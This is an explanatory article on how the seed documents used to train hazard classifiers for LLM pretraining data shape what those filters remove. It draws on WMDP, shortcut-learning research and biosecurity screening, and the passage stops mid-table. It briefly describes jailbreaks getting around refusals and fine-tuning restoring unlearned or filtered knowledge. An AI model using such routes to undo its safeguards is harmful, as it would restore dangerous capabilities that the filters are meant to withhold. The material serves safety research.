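# How the choice of seed documents shapes what a hazardous-text classifier learns

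## Hazard filters and the documents they are trained on

A large language model acquires most of its knowledge during pretraining, when it learns to predict the next word across a corpus of hundreds of millions of documents, most of them web pages. Some of those documents contain information that could help a person do serious harm, for instance with biological or chemical weapons. A hazard filter is software that finds and removes these documents before training begins. Its main part is a classifier, a smaller model that scores each document for how hazardous it appears. Developers train the classifier on seed documents, some labelled hazardous and some labelled harmless, rather than writing its rules by hand. Training adjusts the classifier until its scores separate the two groups.

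### Why developers filter training data

The alternative to filtering is to let the model learn everything, then train it to refuse certain requests or apply unlearning, a family of methods for erasing a body of knowledge from a trained model. Rathi and Radford (2026) argue in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* that a capability is extremely hard to remove once a model has it. Users get around refusals with jailbreaks, prompts written to defeat them, and a little further training restores unlearned knowledge.

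The problem is worst for open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and alter, because the developer cannot recall the copies. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, with and without documents on topics close to biological weapons. They then simulated an attack by training the filtered models further on about 300 million tokens (word fragments) of papers on those topics. The filtered models still had less knowledge of the subject than the unfiltered one had at the start. A blog post, also titled *Deep Ignorance*, from EleutherAI, the non-profit laboratory behind the experiment, explains that a model that never learned how to make a bomb is of little use to a bomb-maker, even if it refuses no requests.

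How long the protection lasts depends a lot on how it is tested. Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, filtered medical text out of the training data of a model with one billion parameters. The model then needed about 100,000 tokens of medical papers to predict such papers as well as an unfiltered model. This result probably differs from that of O'Brien and colleagues partly because they scored answers to exam questions, while Glarou and Jaggi measured how well the model predicts text. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, studied models that learn from protein sequences and undid the filtering of even the largest for about $80 of computing time. The UK's AI Security Institute, in *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026), still ranks stringent filtering among the most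 promising safeguards for open-weight models, because safeguards added after training often cost much less to undo. However accurate the classifier, a filtered model can still use hazardous text that someone puts in its prompt, as O'Brien and colleagues showed.

AI companies filter harmful content out of their pretraining data. OpenAI's documentation for an open-weight model, quoted in Fortune (2025), describes removing such content, especially hazardous biosecurity knowledge. Companies publish few details about these filters, and most of what outsiders know about building them comes from a handful of open experiments.

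### What a filter does to one document

Many pipelines begin with a keyword check, because looking up words takes very little compute. O'Brien and colleagues compiled a list of 6,178 technical terms and sent any document with fewer than two of them straight into the training data. This applied to about 92% of the pretraining documents, and only the rest went on to the classifier. The keyword check is optional. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, an experiment at the AI company Anthropic, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) scored every document.

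The classifier reads a text and returns a score, usually between 0 and 1. The developer picks a threshold and removes documents that score above it from the training data. A threshold of 0.5 removes a document that scores 0.6 but keeps one that scores 0.4. Long documents may not fit into the classifier whole, so O'Brien and colleagues cut them into chunks and flagged a document if any chunk scored above the threshold.

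The conference version of *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2026) illustrates how the filter works with single sentences. One about the philosopher Albert Camus contains no listed term, so the filter keeps it without sending it to the classifier. A reminder to cover your cough contains the word "pathogens", so it goes to the classifier, but it scores below the threshold and the filter keeps it. The opening of a set of instructions for creating a pathogen also goes to the classifier, and the filter removes it because it scores above the threshold.

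Most hazard filters so far classify whole documents, which makes them coarse. Rathi and Radford built a filter for medical text and found that only about half the tokens in the documents it flagged were medical by their own labels, so they prefer to remove individual tokens.

### Why the filter needs seed documents

A hazard definition is a written statement of what the developer wants the filter to remove. A careful person could compare each document with the definition and decide whether to remove it. But the pretraining corpus that O'Brien and colleagues filtered held about 410 million documents, and a person who read one a minute, day and night, would need some 780 years. A large language model reads faster but is expensive to run. Chen and colleagues gave a written definition to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then one of Anthropic's large models. It did best of all their classifiers in a preliminary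 test, but it was too expensive to run over their whole corpus.

Developers therefore apply the definition to a sample. Experts or a large model label thousands of documents, called seeds. Developers then use the seeds to train a classifier that needs little compute to imitate this labelling on all other documents. A positive is a seed labelled hazardous, such as a paper on how a virus passes between animals, even if the label is wrong. A negative is a seed labelled harmless, such as a recipe for bread.

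Rathi and Radford carried out the whole sequence using medicine as proxy knowledge, meaning harmless expert knowledge that stands in for the dangerous kind in public research. Their definition of medicine includes symptoms, treatments, medical devices and human physiology. It excludes psychiatry, public health, cosmetic surgery, and pregnancy and childcare. For their document filter, a large model labelled 128,000 documents as medical or not, and a much smaller classifier learned from the labels. The smaller classifier never received the definition as input, so the exclusion of childcare, however clearly worded, could directly affect the filter only if the sample contained childcare pages labelled "not medical".

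A hazard filter learns its rule from example documents, so what it enforces can differ greatly from the developer's written definition. Suppose a developer defines the hazard as any "information enabling harm", but uses only virology papers as positive examples because a journal archive supplies them in bulk. The negative examples are ordinary web pages. The definition covers fraud and sabotage, but none of the positive examples deal with either. A classifier can separate the two sets perfectly by checking whether a text mentions viruses, or whether it has an abstract and a list of references. Nothing in the training procedure favours a rule about harm over these two, since all three fit the labels. The resulting filter could well remove a paper on the virus that puts stripes on tulip petals, and keep a plainly written page about a danger unrelated to biology.

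Two properties of the seeds mostly determine what the classifier learns in this case. The first is provenance, or where a document was collected. The positives come from a journal archive and the negatives from a web crawl, so anything typical of journals looks like a sign of hazard. The second is how closely the negatives resemble the positives. The bread recipe is a far negative because it shares neither topic nor form with a virology paper. The tulip paper would be a near negative if it were added to the harmless documents. A few hundred papers like it would make "mentions viruses" a poor rule, and the classifier would have to place its boundary between flagged and passed documents somewhere within virology.

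Real filters make similar errors. In a small random sample of what their classifier had removed, O'Brien and colleagues found a news report on oil prices during the Covid pandemic and an encyclopedia entry on a college basketball tournament that the pandemic cut short. The seeds may not fully explain these errors, because the team deliberately set the filter to err toward removing too much. The team used an existing exam on biological proxy knowledge and the WMDP corpora, which are collections of papers that WMDP's makers had already sorted, and did not write its own definition of a hazard. In projects that work this way, the seeds are the closest thing to a definition.

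### Kinds of classifier and what each takes from its seeds

The simplest classifiers count words. FastText, which Chen and colleagues tried, represents a document by its words and pairs of adjacent words, and learns from the seed documents how much each should raise or lower the score. A word that appears in none of the seeds has no learned effect on the score.

An encoder is a model that turns a passage into a set of numbers representing its content and does not write text. It learns about synonyms and context from general text before it is fine-tuned, so it can respond sensibly to words that the seeds lack. Fine-tuning then adjusts its parameters using the seeds. O'Brien and colleagues used a fine-tuned encoder, ModernBERT-Large, to review every document that the keyword check sent to it. This review took less than 1% of the computation required to train the language model.

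A probe leaves the language model unchanged and fits a simple formula, in effect a weighted sum, to the numbers the model computes internally as it processes text. The seed documents determine only the weights. Rathi and Radford chose probes partly because a simple formula on top of a frozen model should be less prone to pick up misleading correlations, which is a concern when the labels contain mistakes. A probe can still pick them up, for example if the model's internal numbers reflect whether a text is a journal article and that correlates with the labels.

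Prompted language models also depend on labelled documents, even though they are not trained on seeds. The developer puts the hazard definition into the instructions, and usually chooses the wording by trying several versions on labelled documents and keeping the best. O'Brien and colleagues tuned a prompt for Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model from Meta, until it performed well on labelled documents they had set aside. They then used the model to label about 75,000 web documents, which became seeds for the encoder, so the original labels influenced the new ones through the prompt.

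Chen and colleagues also tried a method that learns only from positive examples. They trained one copy of a language model further on hazardous documents and left another copy unchanged. If the further-trained copy predicts a new document much better than the unchanged copy does, the document probably resembles those hazardous documents, and the method labels it hazardous. The resemblance can be of any kind, including style.

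Even keyword lists can be built from seed documents. O'Brien and colleagues had a language model extract technical terms from 15,231 positives, then kept only the terms that had at least 40% of their occurrences in the positives rather than in general biology papers. The remaining terms included "bioinformatics", the name of a mostly harmless field.

### Judging a filter

Precision is the share of flagged documents that are hazardous. If a filter flags 100 documents and 44 are hazardous, its precision is 44%. Recall is the share of hazardous documents that the filter flags. If a corpus holds 100 hazardous documents and the filter flags 98 of them, its recall is 98%. O'Brien and colleagues measured similar figures for their keyword list on a mixed test set of scientific papers and web documents. Because the list missed very little but flagged many harmless documents, they used a classifier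 to check the documents it flagged.

Precision depends heavily on the base rate, the share of documents the filter sorts that are truly hazardous. For example, a filter might catch 95% of hazardous documents and wrongly flag 1% of harmless ones. On a test set with 1,000 documents of each kind, it flags 950 hazardous and 10 harmless documents, for a precision of 99%. On a million web pages of which 1,000 are hazardous, a base rate of 0.1%, the same filter still catches 950 hazardous pages but also flags 9,990 harmless ones, and its precision falls to about 9%.

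Distribution shift is a difference between the documents a classifier was trained on and those it has to sort. For example, a classifier trained on journal papers might have to sort forum threads and lecture transcripts. Its error rates can then change, and testing it on more journal papers will not reveal the change. Chen and colleagues suspected such a shift when the classifier that had done best on model-written test documents did not help on the real corpus.

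Measurements such as precision and recall require labelled documents, which often come from the same collection as the training seeds. A filter that had learned only to detect mentions of viruses would score nearly perfectly on a new batch of virology papers and web pages. A filter that had learned the definition of hazardous text would score just as well, so the test can't distinguish the two. To find out which one they have built, developers have to ask what the filter would remove if the seeds changed but the definition stayed the same.

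## How two piles of documents become a hazard score

An ideal classifier's score for a document depends on how common similar documents are among the positives and among the negatives, and on the sizes of the two piles, so the effect of changing the seeds can be calculated. The definition of hazard affects the score only through the labels.

### What the score measures

If the classifier cannot tell 100 seeds apart, 80 of them positive and 20 negative, it has to give them all the same score, s. Training adds a penalty of −log s for each positive and −log(1 − s) for each negative, so a confident mistake gets a large penalty. The total penalty, −80 log s − 20 log(1 − s), is smallest when s is 0.8. The best score for a document is therefore the share of positives among the seeds that look the same to the classifier.

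Let p(x | positives) stand for the probability that a random document from the source of the positives looks like document x, and p(x | negatives) for the same probability among the negatives. With P positives and N negatives in the training set, the share of positives among the seeds that look like x is:

score = P × p(x | positives) / [ P × p(x | positives) + N × p(x | negatives) ]

Dividing the score by one minus the score gives the odds, and the logarithm of the odds splits into two terms:

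log odds = log [ p(x | positives) / p(x | negatives) ] + log ( P / N )

The first term, the log-ratio, compares how typical the document is of each pile. The second, the prior term, depends only on the sizes of the piles. If a developer adds negatives of the same kind until there are ten for every positive, a document that used to score 0.8 (odds of 4) now scores 0.29 (odds of 0.4). All other scores fall too, but the documents stay in the same order, so developers can correct scores for the base rate of a real corpus after training.

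This is an old result in statistics. Thomas, Dutta and colleagues (2016), in *Likelihood-free inference by ratio estimation*, proved that logistic regression, a standard classifier trained with this penalty, arrives at the log-ratio when it has enough examples. They wanted the ratio itself, for use with simulations whose probabilities took too much computation to calculate. *Generalized Bayesian Likelihood-Free Inference* (2021) gives a short proof that includes the prior term. Both proofs assume unlimited data and a classifier flexible enough to represent the answer. A classifier with a simple formula gives an exact estimate only in special cases, such as when both piles follow distributions from the same exponential family, a broad class with a common mathematical form. *Efficient and Provable Algorithms for Covariate Shift* (2025), which discusses that case, also notes that the method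 recovers the ratio without recovering either distribution. A hazard classifier can therefore be very good at its task without containing a description of hazardous text, because it can rely on how one pile differs from the other.

Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues (2025), in *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold*, applied the formula to filters that select high-quality text for pretraining. These filters keep the highest-scoring documents, whereas a hazard filter removes them, but the mathematics is the same. A document scores highly only if documents like it are common in the first pile and rare in the second. The researchers used KnowledgePile as their high-quality pile, sorted its documents into ten groups by score, and trained language models on the web text that the filter kept. As the filter became stricter, the models got steadily better at predicting the top-scoring tenth of KnowledgePile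 and much worse at predicting the bottom tenth. The filter had selected web text that resembled only the part of KnowledgePile least like ordinary web text. In a hazard filter with web pages as negatives, the same effect would lower the scores of hazardous documents written like web pages.

### Form, topic and hazard

A document's resemblance to a pile has many components, and three of them matter most here. Form is how the document is written and laid out, such as whether it has an abstract and references. Topic is what it is about. The hazard signal is whatever in the content would actually help someone do harm. If the three are independent of one another within each pile, probabilities multiply and the log-ratio becomes a sum:

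log-ratio = log [ p(form | positives) / p(form | negatives) ] + log [ p(topic | positives) / p(topic | negatives) ] + log [ p(hazard signal | positives) / p(hazard signal | negatives) ]

The developer wants only the last term, but the classifier adds up all three. A term is zero only when the two piles match on it. For example, if 95% of the positives and 95% of the negatives are research papers, the form term is log 1, which is zero.

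Form, topic and hazard are not independent, though assuming they are makes the formula simpler. Detailed laboratory methods appear mostly in research papers, so form and hazard are correlated, and adding their terms as if they were independent counts some of the evidence twice. A more serious problem is that hazard often depends on a combination of features. Instructions for growing a culture, for example, can be hazardous if the culture is a pathogen but are harmless if it is yoghurt. An exact version of the formula would keep the form term, replace the topic term with one for topic given form, and replace the hazard term with one for hazard given both. What the classifier can learn about hazard would then depend on whether the seeds include harmless documents of the same form and topic as the positives.

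### One set of positives and three piles of negatives

Even the simple version shows how much the negatives matter. The shares below are invented. A developer could use any of the three negative piles with the same positives and the same hazard definition.

| Pile | In research-paper form | On infectious agents | With a true hazard signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positives | 95% | 90% | 60% |
| A: general web pages | 5% | 2% | 0.5% |
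| B: biology papers, chosen to exclude infectious agents | 95% | 2% | 0.5% |
| C: harmless virology papers | 95% | 90% | 5% |

Only 60% of the positives carry a true hazard signal because some labels are wrong and some papers are merely close to the subject. The 2% in pile B are papers that the exclusion missed, and the 5% in pile C represents labelling mistakes.

Suppose a classifier trained on pile A scores a harmless virology paper, and the positive and negative piles are equally large, so the prior term is zero. The paper's form multiplies the odds of a positive by 0.95/0.05, or 19, and its topic multiplies them by 0.90/0.02, or 45. Together they raise the odds 855-fold. The absence of a hazard signal multiplies the odds by 0.40/0.995, or about 0.4. That cuts them by more than half but still leaves them at about 344 to 1, which corresponds to a score of 344/345, or 0.997.

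Under pile B the form factor falls to 1, because both piles consist of papers. The product is then 45 × 0.4, or about 18, which gives a score of 0.95. Under pile C the topic factor is also 1, so only the hazard factor remains. It is now 0.40/0.95, which gives a score of 0.30. The rest of the next table comes from the same calculation for other documents. Its last column uses a negative pile made of equal parts of A, B and C.

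| Document | A | B | C | Equal mix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless virology paper | 0.997 | 0.95 | 0.30 | 0.55 |
| Harmless cancer paper | 0.44 | 0.04 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Cooking page | 0.002 | 0.04 | 0.30 | 0.006 |
| Hazardous virology paper | above 0.999 | above 0.999 | 0.92 | 0.97 |
| Hazardous web page on another subject | 0.39 | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.64 |

Under pile A, the hazardous web page scores lower than the harmless cancer paper, so any threshold low enough to remove the page also removes the paper. Under pile B, the page scores higher than the cancer paper but still lower than the harmless virology paper. Pile C is the only one under which every hazardous document scores higher than every harmless one.

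Pile C has a different weakness. With it, the cooking page scores 0.30, the same as the virology paper. Cooking pages are neither papers nor about infectious agents, and documents of that kind are equally rare in pile C and among the positives, so neither form nor topic changes their score. A developer who lowered the threshold to 0.25 to catch more hazards would delete the entire web. Even the 0.30 is optimistic, because it assumes that the training data include enough documents far from virology to estimate a ratio for them. A real pile of virology papers contains no recipes. Recipes, like most of the text the filter has to sort, would therefore be scored by extrapolation, and their scores could be almost anything.

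A negative pile therefore needs a mixture of near and far documents. With the equal mix, the cooking page falls to 0.006 and a threshold of 0.6 separates the hazardous documents from the harmless ones, though narrowly. The proportions also matter. If the mix contains eight parts of web pages to one part each of B and C, the harmless virology paper rises to 0.80 and the hazardous web page falls to 0.44, so the harmless document again scores higher. Mixing also breaks the independence assumption, since most documents on infectious agents in the mixed pile are papers. To reproduce the last column exactly, a classifier has to respond to combinations of form, topic and hazard instead of adding a fixed weight for each.

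### Why neural networks make the problem harder to see

An ideal classifier weighs each cue by how well it separates the piles. Neural networks also favour cues that are easy to learn, and a developer cannot identify the cues a network uses by reading its weights. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) gave this problem its usual name in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, where a shortcut is a rule that works on the training data and on test data of the same kind but fails when conditions change. They trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. The stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons were in the other two corners. The network easily classified new pictures with the same layout but guessed at random when the shapes appeared elsewhere, because it had learned location instead of shape.

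One of the cases they collected closely resembles the provenance problem. A network that detected pneumonia in X-rays did surprisingly badly on scans from hospitals outside its training data. It had learned to recognise the hospital, for example from a metal token visible on the scan, and could predict pneumonia fairly well from that because the disease was more common at some hospitals than others.

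In the star-and-moon example, a classifier could fit the training pictures by using shape, location or the number of white pixels, since moons were smaller than stars. Geirhos and colleagues observed that no test on pictures of the same kind can distinguish these three rules. For hazard filters, such a test can even favor the wrong rule. With the positives and pile A from the example above, a rule that flags every research paper and ignores content is right on 95% of held-out seeds, which the developer kept out of training for testing. A rule that detects the true hazard signal perfectly is right on only 80%, because 40% of the positives lack the signal. A developer who chose by held-out accuracy would therefore pick the classifier that detects research papers. Switching to pile C lowers the best achievable accuracy from 97% to 78%, even though the resulting filter ranks virology papers better.

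Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, separated two reasons why a network uses a cue. Predictivity is how reliably the cue indicates the label, which the log-ratio measures. Availability is how easily the network can extract the cue from the input. They built artificial data with two cues, one correct 90% of the time and the other 85%, and made the less predictive cue 64 times larger in the input. Networks relied on that cue far more than an optimal classifier would, and the effect was stronger in deeper networks. Linear models, which only add up weighted inputs, showed little of this bias. In a version with images, a network relied more on whichever object covered more pixels, even when the smaller object was more predictive.

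Text may have an equivalent of pixel area, since the style of a journal article runs through every paragraph while the content that makes it hazardous may occupy a few sentences. If the image results carry over to text, a network would rely on style more than the ratio justifies, but Hermann and colleagues did not test this. Their result for linear models offers some support for Rathi and Radford's choice of probes, though what a probe can easily extract depends on the nonlinear model underneath.

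An easy cue can keep a model from learning a harder one during training. In *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026) studied a small network whose correct label depends on whether two inputs match. Neither input alone predicts the label. A third input is irrelevant to the rule but agrees with the label in almost every training example. They proved that the network learns the irrelevant input first, and exponentially fast. When exceptions become rare enough, the network's accuracy approaches 100% on examples where the irrelevant input agrees with the label and 0% on the exceptions. This happens even with enough data to learn the true rule if the irrelevant input were absent. Once the easy cue produces confident, mostly correct scores, the training penalty is too small to push the network to learn much else.

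Hazard resembles the two-input rule in that it requires both a dangerous subject and usable detail, whereas "comes from a journal" is a single cue that may hold for almost every positive. The analogy is loose, because the theorem covers a two-layer network trained from scratch on artificial data. LaBonte and Muthukumar also report preliminary evidence that when exceptions remain a constant share of the data, the network eventually learns the true rule but still keeps the irrelevant one.

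Two other studies from 2026 bear on how many exceptions a seed set needs. In *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, networks learned a shortcut more easily when it correlated more strongly with the correct label. Availability therefore rises with predictivity, and two piles that differ cleanly in provenance strengthen the provenance cue in both ways. According to *When Data Imbalance Helps*, once a network has learned the shortcut, examples that fit it cause almost no further adjustment, so the few that contradict it drive most of the remaining learning. This can be enough to overcome the shortcut in a capable model, but it requires some contradicting examples, and a seed set of virology papers and web pages may have almost none.

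### Whether a pretrained encoder ignores form

Most of these results come from networks trained from scratch. A hazard classifier usually starts from a pretrained encoder, so it seems reasonable to expect its score to depend on a document's dangerous content rather than its reference list. Evidence from language tasks partly supports this.

Warstadt, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Which Features Matter*, tested the idea by fine-tuning encoders on sentences that fitted two rules equally well. In one task, every positive sentence had a main verb ending in "-ing" and contained the word "the", while the negatives had neither. They then tested the encoders on sentences where the two rules gave opposite answers. Across 20 such tasks, encoders pretrained on up to a billion words mostly followed the superficial rule, even though separate tests showed that most of them could detect the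 grammatical feature when nothing else fitted the labels. RoBERTa, pretrained on roughly 30 billion words, often followed the grammatical rule but still followed the superficial one much of the time. It largely ignored sentence length but relied heavily on whether a sentence was in title case.

So pretraining can make a classifier more likely to rely on meaning. The seeds cannot explain the difference, because every encoder was fine-tuned on the same sentences. Newer encoders have had more pretraining than RoBERTa and may do better, but more pretraining does not help with every cue. In *UNMASK*, Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) trained RoBERTa and the older encoder BERT on the same data and compared the accidental cues they used. They had a language model remove a suspected cue from a text without changing the text's meaning, and counted the cue as used if the classifier's prediction shifted.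 In a task about whether one sentence follows from another, BERT used nine of ten cues and RoBERTa used six. On a separate test designed to catch classifiers that only match words between the sentences, BERT was right about 52% of the time and RoBERTa 74%.

On toxic comments the order reversed. Comments that mention a religion or an ethnic group are more often toxic in the training data, and a classifier can learn to treat the mention itself as a sign of toxicity. Ravuru and Srivastava sorted the comments by label and by the group mentioned, and looked at the category where each classifier did worst. RoBERTa got 55.7% right there, against BERT's 59.0%. Hazard filtering looks more like this task than like the first one, since an infectious agent, like a religion, is a subject that both harmful and harmless documents mention. Their method also finds only cues that fit into a short computer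 program, so it would miss most differences of style and topic. Pretrained encoders do respond to form in deployed filters for educational text, which raise a page's score when only its presentation changes, as Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz (2026) found in *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?*

Even a classifier built on an encoder that ignored form could learn to detect topic instead of harm if either one separated the two sets of seed documents. Whether a text is about viruses is also part of its meaning, and pretraining makes topics very easy to recognise because they help predict which words come next.

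When several cues match the labels equally well, regularisation also affects which ones a classifier relies on. Regularisation is a penalty on large weights that keeps a classifier from fitting noise. Suppose a probe has two cues that match the labels perfectly, journal form and hazard, and the encoder's internal numbers represent form twice as strongly as hazard. The most common penalty, on the squares of the weights, gives form 80% of the influence on the score and hazard 20%, so the probe flags a harmless journal paper. With the same seeds and labels, a penalty on the absolute size of the weights, which Thomas and colleagues used to discard unneeded inputs, gives form all of the influence.

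Warstadt and colleagues reliably shifted the encoders by including a small number of training sentences on which the two rules disagreed. An encoder pretrained on a billion words generally switched to the grammatical rule once these sentences made up 0.1% to 0.3% of its training data. In one task, RoBERTa needed only ten in 10,000. The encoder pretrained on just a million words never switched completely, even at 1%. For a hazard filter, the equivalent would be harmless virology papers among the negatives and plainly written hazardous pages among the positives. The proportion needed is probably higher, since harm is a more abstract property than a verb ending. Someone also has to suspect the accidental cue before they can collect documents that contradict it.

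## Where the positive documents come from

Truly hazardous documents are rare, and the people best able to recognise them have good reason not to publish a collection. Developers therefore take their positive examples from sources that someone has already partly sorted. They use documents used to write an exam, results of keyword searches in scientific archives, web pages labelled by a language model, or text that a language model generates on request, so what counts as "positive" depends on the source.

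### Papers behind exam questions

The positives in the experiment by O'Brien and colleagues came from the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark (WMDP), an exam that measures what language models know about subjects close to biological, chemical and cyber weapons. According to *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024), academics and technical consultants wrote its 4,157 multiple-choice questions at a cost of more than $200,000, and at least two experts from different organisations checked each one.

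Li and colleagues deliberately left the most dangerous knowledge out of the exam. They distinguish basic science, which a model should keep, from expert knowledge closely related to weapons and instructions for the weapons themselves. Their questions cover only the expert knowledge, reasoning that a model without it also lacks much of what a weapon-maker would need. They withheld another 122 biology questions because they contained sensitive information.

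The first version had 1,520 biology questions on six topics: dual-use virology (work on viruses that could help or harm), past biological weapons and terrorism, the reconstruction and editing of viruses, research that makes potential pandemic pathogens more dangerous, viral vectors, and ways dangerous material could become easier to obtain. Viral vectors are viruses that researchers modify to carry genes into cells, for example in gene therapy. Li and colleagues acknowledge the medical benefits, but they included the topic because they thought wide public access to the details would do little good and might do harm. Viral vectors account for 345 questions, more than a fifth of the total.

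Unlearning methods need running text to work on, so the team also released a forget corpus, a set of texts that a model should no longer know. The biology forget corpus consists of 24,453 papers from PubMed, a database of biomedical research, and Li and colleagues describe it as the papers behind the exam questions. (A retain corpus of general biology papers goes with it.)

A paper can be useful to a question writer without being hazardous. The writer might take one fact from an otherwise harmless paper, or use it to come up with a plausible wrong answer. The corpus also holds about 16 papers for every question, so many of them may have contributed very little. O'Brien and colleagues point out that WMDP's developers did not publish which paper led to which question. Outsiders therefore cannot look up the passage that led to a paper's inclusion.

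The label probably also misses some sensitive papers, because the corpus, as its makers describe it, excludes any paper used only for the 122 withheld questions. In April 2024, after the corpus came out, the project removed some public biology questions for "insufficient dual-use potential", according to release notes reproduced by the software index ecosyste.ms. The version that O'Brien and colleagues used had 1,273 biology questions. The notes mention no matching removal of papers, so some papers may be labeled positive because of a question the makers have since dropped.

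Researchers have to apply for the biology corpus to the Center for AI Safety (CAIS) and SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, both of which worked on WMDP. On the application form, *Access to CAIS & SecureBio WMDP-Bio Unlearning Forget Corpora*, applicants name their institutions and collaborators and agree not to share the papers without permission. This is a reasonable precaution for a ready-made reading list on dangerous subjects, but it makes the labels harder for outsiders to check.

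Some documents the resulting filter removed look like ordinary medicine. O'Brien and colleagues printed a few randomly chosen examples of removed documents from a database of scientific papers. One reviews whether infections contribute to Crohn's disease, and another measures small molecules in the blood cells of people with hepatitis B. The filter's low threshold explains part of this, and the rest probably comes from the positive documents, which include many similar papers.

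### Whether the filter needs the whole corpus

*LLM Unlearning Reveals a Stronger-Than-Expected Coreset Effect in Current Benchmarks* (Pal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested how much of a forget corpus is needed for unlearning. Before unlearning, a seven-billion-parameter model answered about 65% of the WMDP biology questions correctly. Unlearning with the full corpus reduced this to 31%, and unlearning with a random 5% of the corpus reduced it to 28%, close to the 25% expected from guessing. The model kept nearly all its general knowledge in both cases.

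The small samples needed longer training. With 1% of the corpus, the method needed more than 70 passes over the texts to match the usual single pass over the whole corpus. Three more elaborate ways of choosing the sample gave no clear advantage over picking papers at random. Pal and colleagues also note that the standard unlearning method uses only the first 600 papers of the corpus. A 5% sample is 30 papers if "full" means those 600, or about 1,200 if it means all 24,453.

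The researchers then had a language model pick out the words in the papers most relevant to biosecurity and deleted everything else, leaving strings of technical terms in their original order. Unlearning on these strings for 300 passes achieved most of the effect. This is less surprising given the passages they print from the corpus. One passage, for example, uses a lot of medical vocabulary to explain which bacteria turn up most often in urine samples and which antibiotics they resist, but has no information that would help someone make a weapon.

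Pal and colleagues suspect that the papers are so similar that a few can replace the rest. This is only indirect evidence about classifiers, because unlearning needs only text that evokes a subject, which a list of terms can do, whereas a classifier must also classify harmless text about the same subject. Even so, 15,000 such papers probably give a classifier much less variety than one would expect from so many, and another 10,000 from the same source would mostly repeat the vocabulary. The remaining papers do have some use in unlearning. In one test, a model that had unlearned from a small sample recovered the knowledge faster when the researchers later trained it on school mathematics problems.

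### Passages from GitHub

Li and colleagues built the cybersecurity forget corpus by searching GitHub, a site where programmers share code and documentation, for about twenty phrases related to attacking computer systems. They then had Mixtral, an open-weight language model, rate each passage from 0 to 10 and kept only those that scored 9 or higher.

The instructions to Mixtral in effect define a hazardous passage as one with enough procedure, detail or code for a reader to carry out an attack. Passages that discuss attacks in less detail do not count, even if they come from a textbook on the subject. This label is closer to what a hazard filter needs than the biology label is, because it requires both a dangerous subject and usable detail.

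However, the cut-off of 9 excludes passages that Mixtral would rate 6, 7 or 8 from the forget corpus. These are the doubtful cases from which a classifier could learn where to place its boundary. The corpus also contains nothing from outside GitHub and nothing that the search phrases missed, because Mixtral only filtered the search results.

The same passages can serve as positives for one filter and negatives for another. O'Brien and colleagues correctly added the cybersecurity corpus to their negatives, since they wanted to remove only biological knowledge. But a developer who reused their seeds for a general hazard filter would train it to pass detailed guides to breaking into computers.

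### Screening preprints for dual-use research

A developer can search the literature directly instead of borrowing an exam's reading list. In *The Biosecurity Blind Spot*, Sharma, Singh and colleagues (2026) searched bioRxiv, a server where biologists post papers before peer review. They suggest their method could help developers choose which documents to filter out of pretraining data.

Sharma and colleagues began with the titles and abstracts of 52,713 preprints from 2024 and 2025. A keyword filter, built from American and international lists of controlled agents and techniques, kept 2,361, or 4.5%. They gave the 1,000 most recent of these to GPT-4.1, a language model from OpenAI, which scored each from 0 to 5 on 17 criteria. Twelve criteria follow official categories of dual-use research and of work on potential pandemic pathogens. The researchers devised the other five to capture technical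 detail that might help someone misuse an agent. They ran each assessment three times, averaged the scores, and flagged a preprint if its average on any criterion was at least 3.

This flagged 232 preprints. If the other keyword matches were flagged at the same rate, the collection would yield about 550 positives, or roughly 1% of its preprints.

A flag can be weak evidence that an abstract is hazardous. One criterion is only that the research involves a pathogen that could plausibly cause a pandemic, and a vaccine study could meet it. The instructions also let the model count indirect evidence, such as an experimental set-up that implies a concern the abstract never mentions. Sharma and colleagues give the example of a study of how a bat virus infects cells and evades their defences, which serves public health but averaged more than 3 on three criteria. Only 53 of the 232 flagged abstracts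 scored at least 3 on any of the criteria for technical detail. The other 179 were flagged for the kind of research they described.

Sharma and colleagues report no comparison between GPT-4.1's scores and those of human experts. They measured how consistently GPT-4.1 repeated its own scores, using Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. None of the 17 criteria reached 0.80, the usual standard for firm conclusions, though the one about pandemic pathogens came close at 0.78. GPT-4.1 was much less consistent when judging whether an abstract revealed useful technical detail. Four of the five criteria for this fell below 0.67, the minimum for exploratory work, and one scored only 0.33.

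Abstracts may be the wrong place to look for such detail, since authors put it in the methods section and supplements, which the screen did not cover. A developer who used the full text of the flagged papers as positives would be training on text that neither GPT-4.1 nor a person had assessed.

The choice of model also matters. GPT-4.1 gave the keyword-matched preprints an average score of 1.16 across all criteria. The open-weight model gpt-oss-120b gave them 0.19, and would probably have flagged far fewer with the same cut-off of 3.

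To check the keyword filter, Sharma and colleagues scored 500 biology preprints that matched no keyword. The average score was 0.02, which is reassuring about the typical unmatched preprint but doesn't rule out rare exceptions. The filter set aside more than 50,000 preprints, so one missed hazard in every 500 would mean about 100 missed documents. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that keyword matching misses relevant work that uses different words.

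### How the term list changes the yield

Keyword filters depend on someone's choice of keywords, even though they look objective because anyone can rerun them and get the same result. In *A Biosecurity Agent for Lifecycle LLM Biosecurity Alignment*, Meng and Zhang (2025) applied three term lists to CORD-19, a large collection of research articles on coronaviruses and related subjects. With each list, they removed every record that contained a match.

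They also used the lists to screen 30 harmful and 30 safe requests to a chatbot, allowing some near matches in spelling. The counts in the last two columns are calculated from the rates they report.

| Term list | CORD-19 records removed | Harmful requests blocked (of 30) | Safe requests blocked (of 30) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compact list | 0.46% | 13 | 1 |
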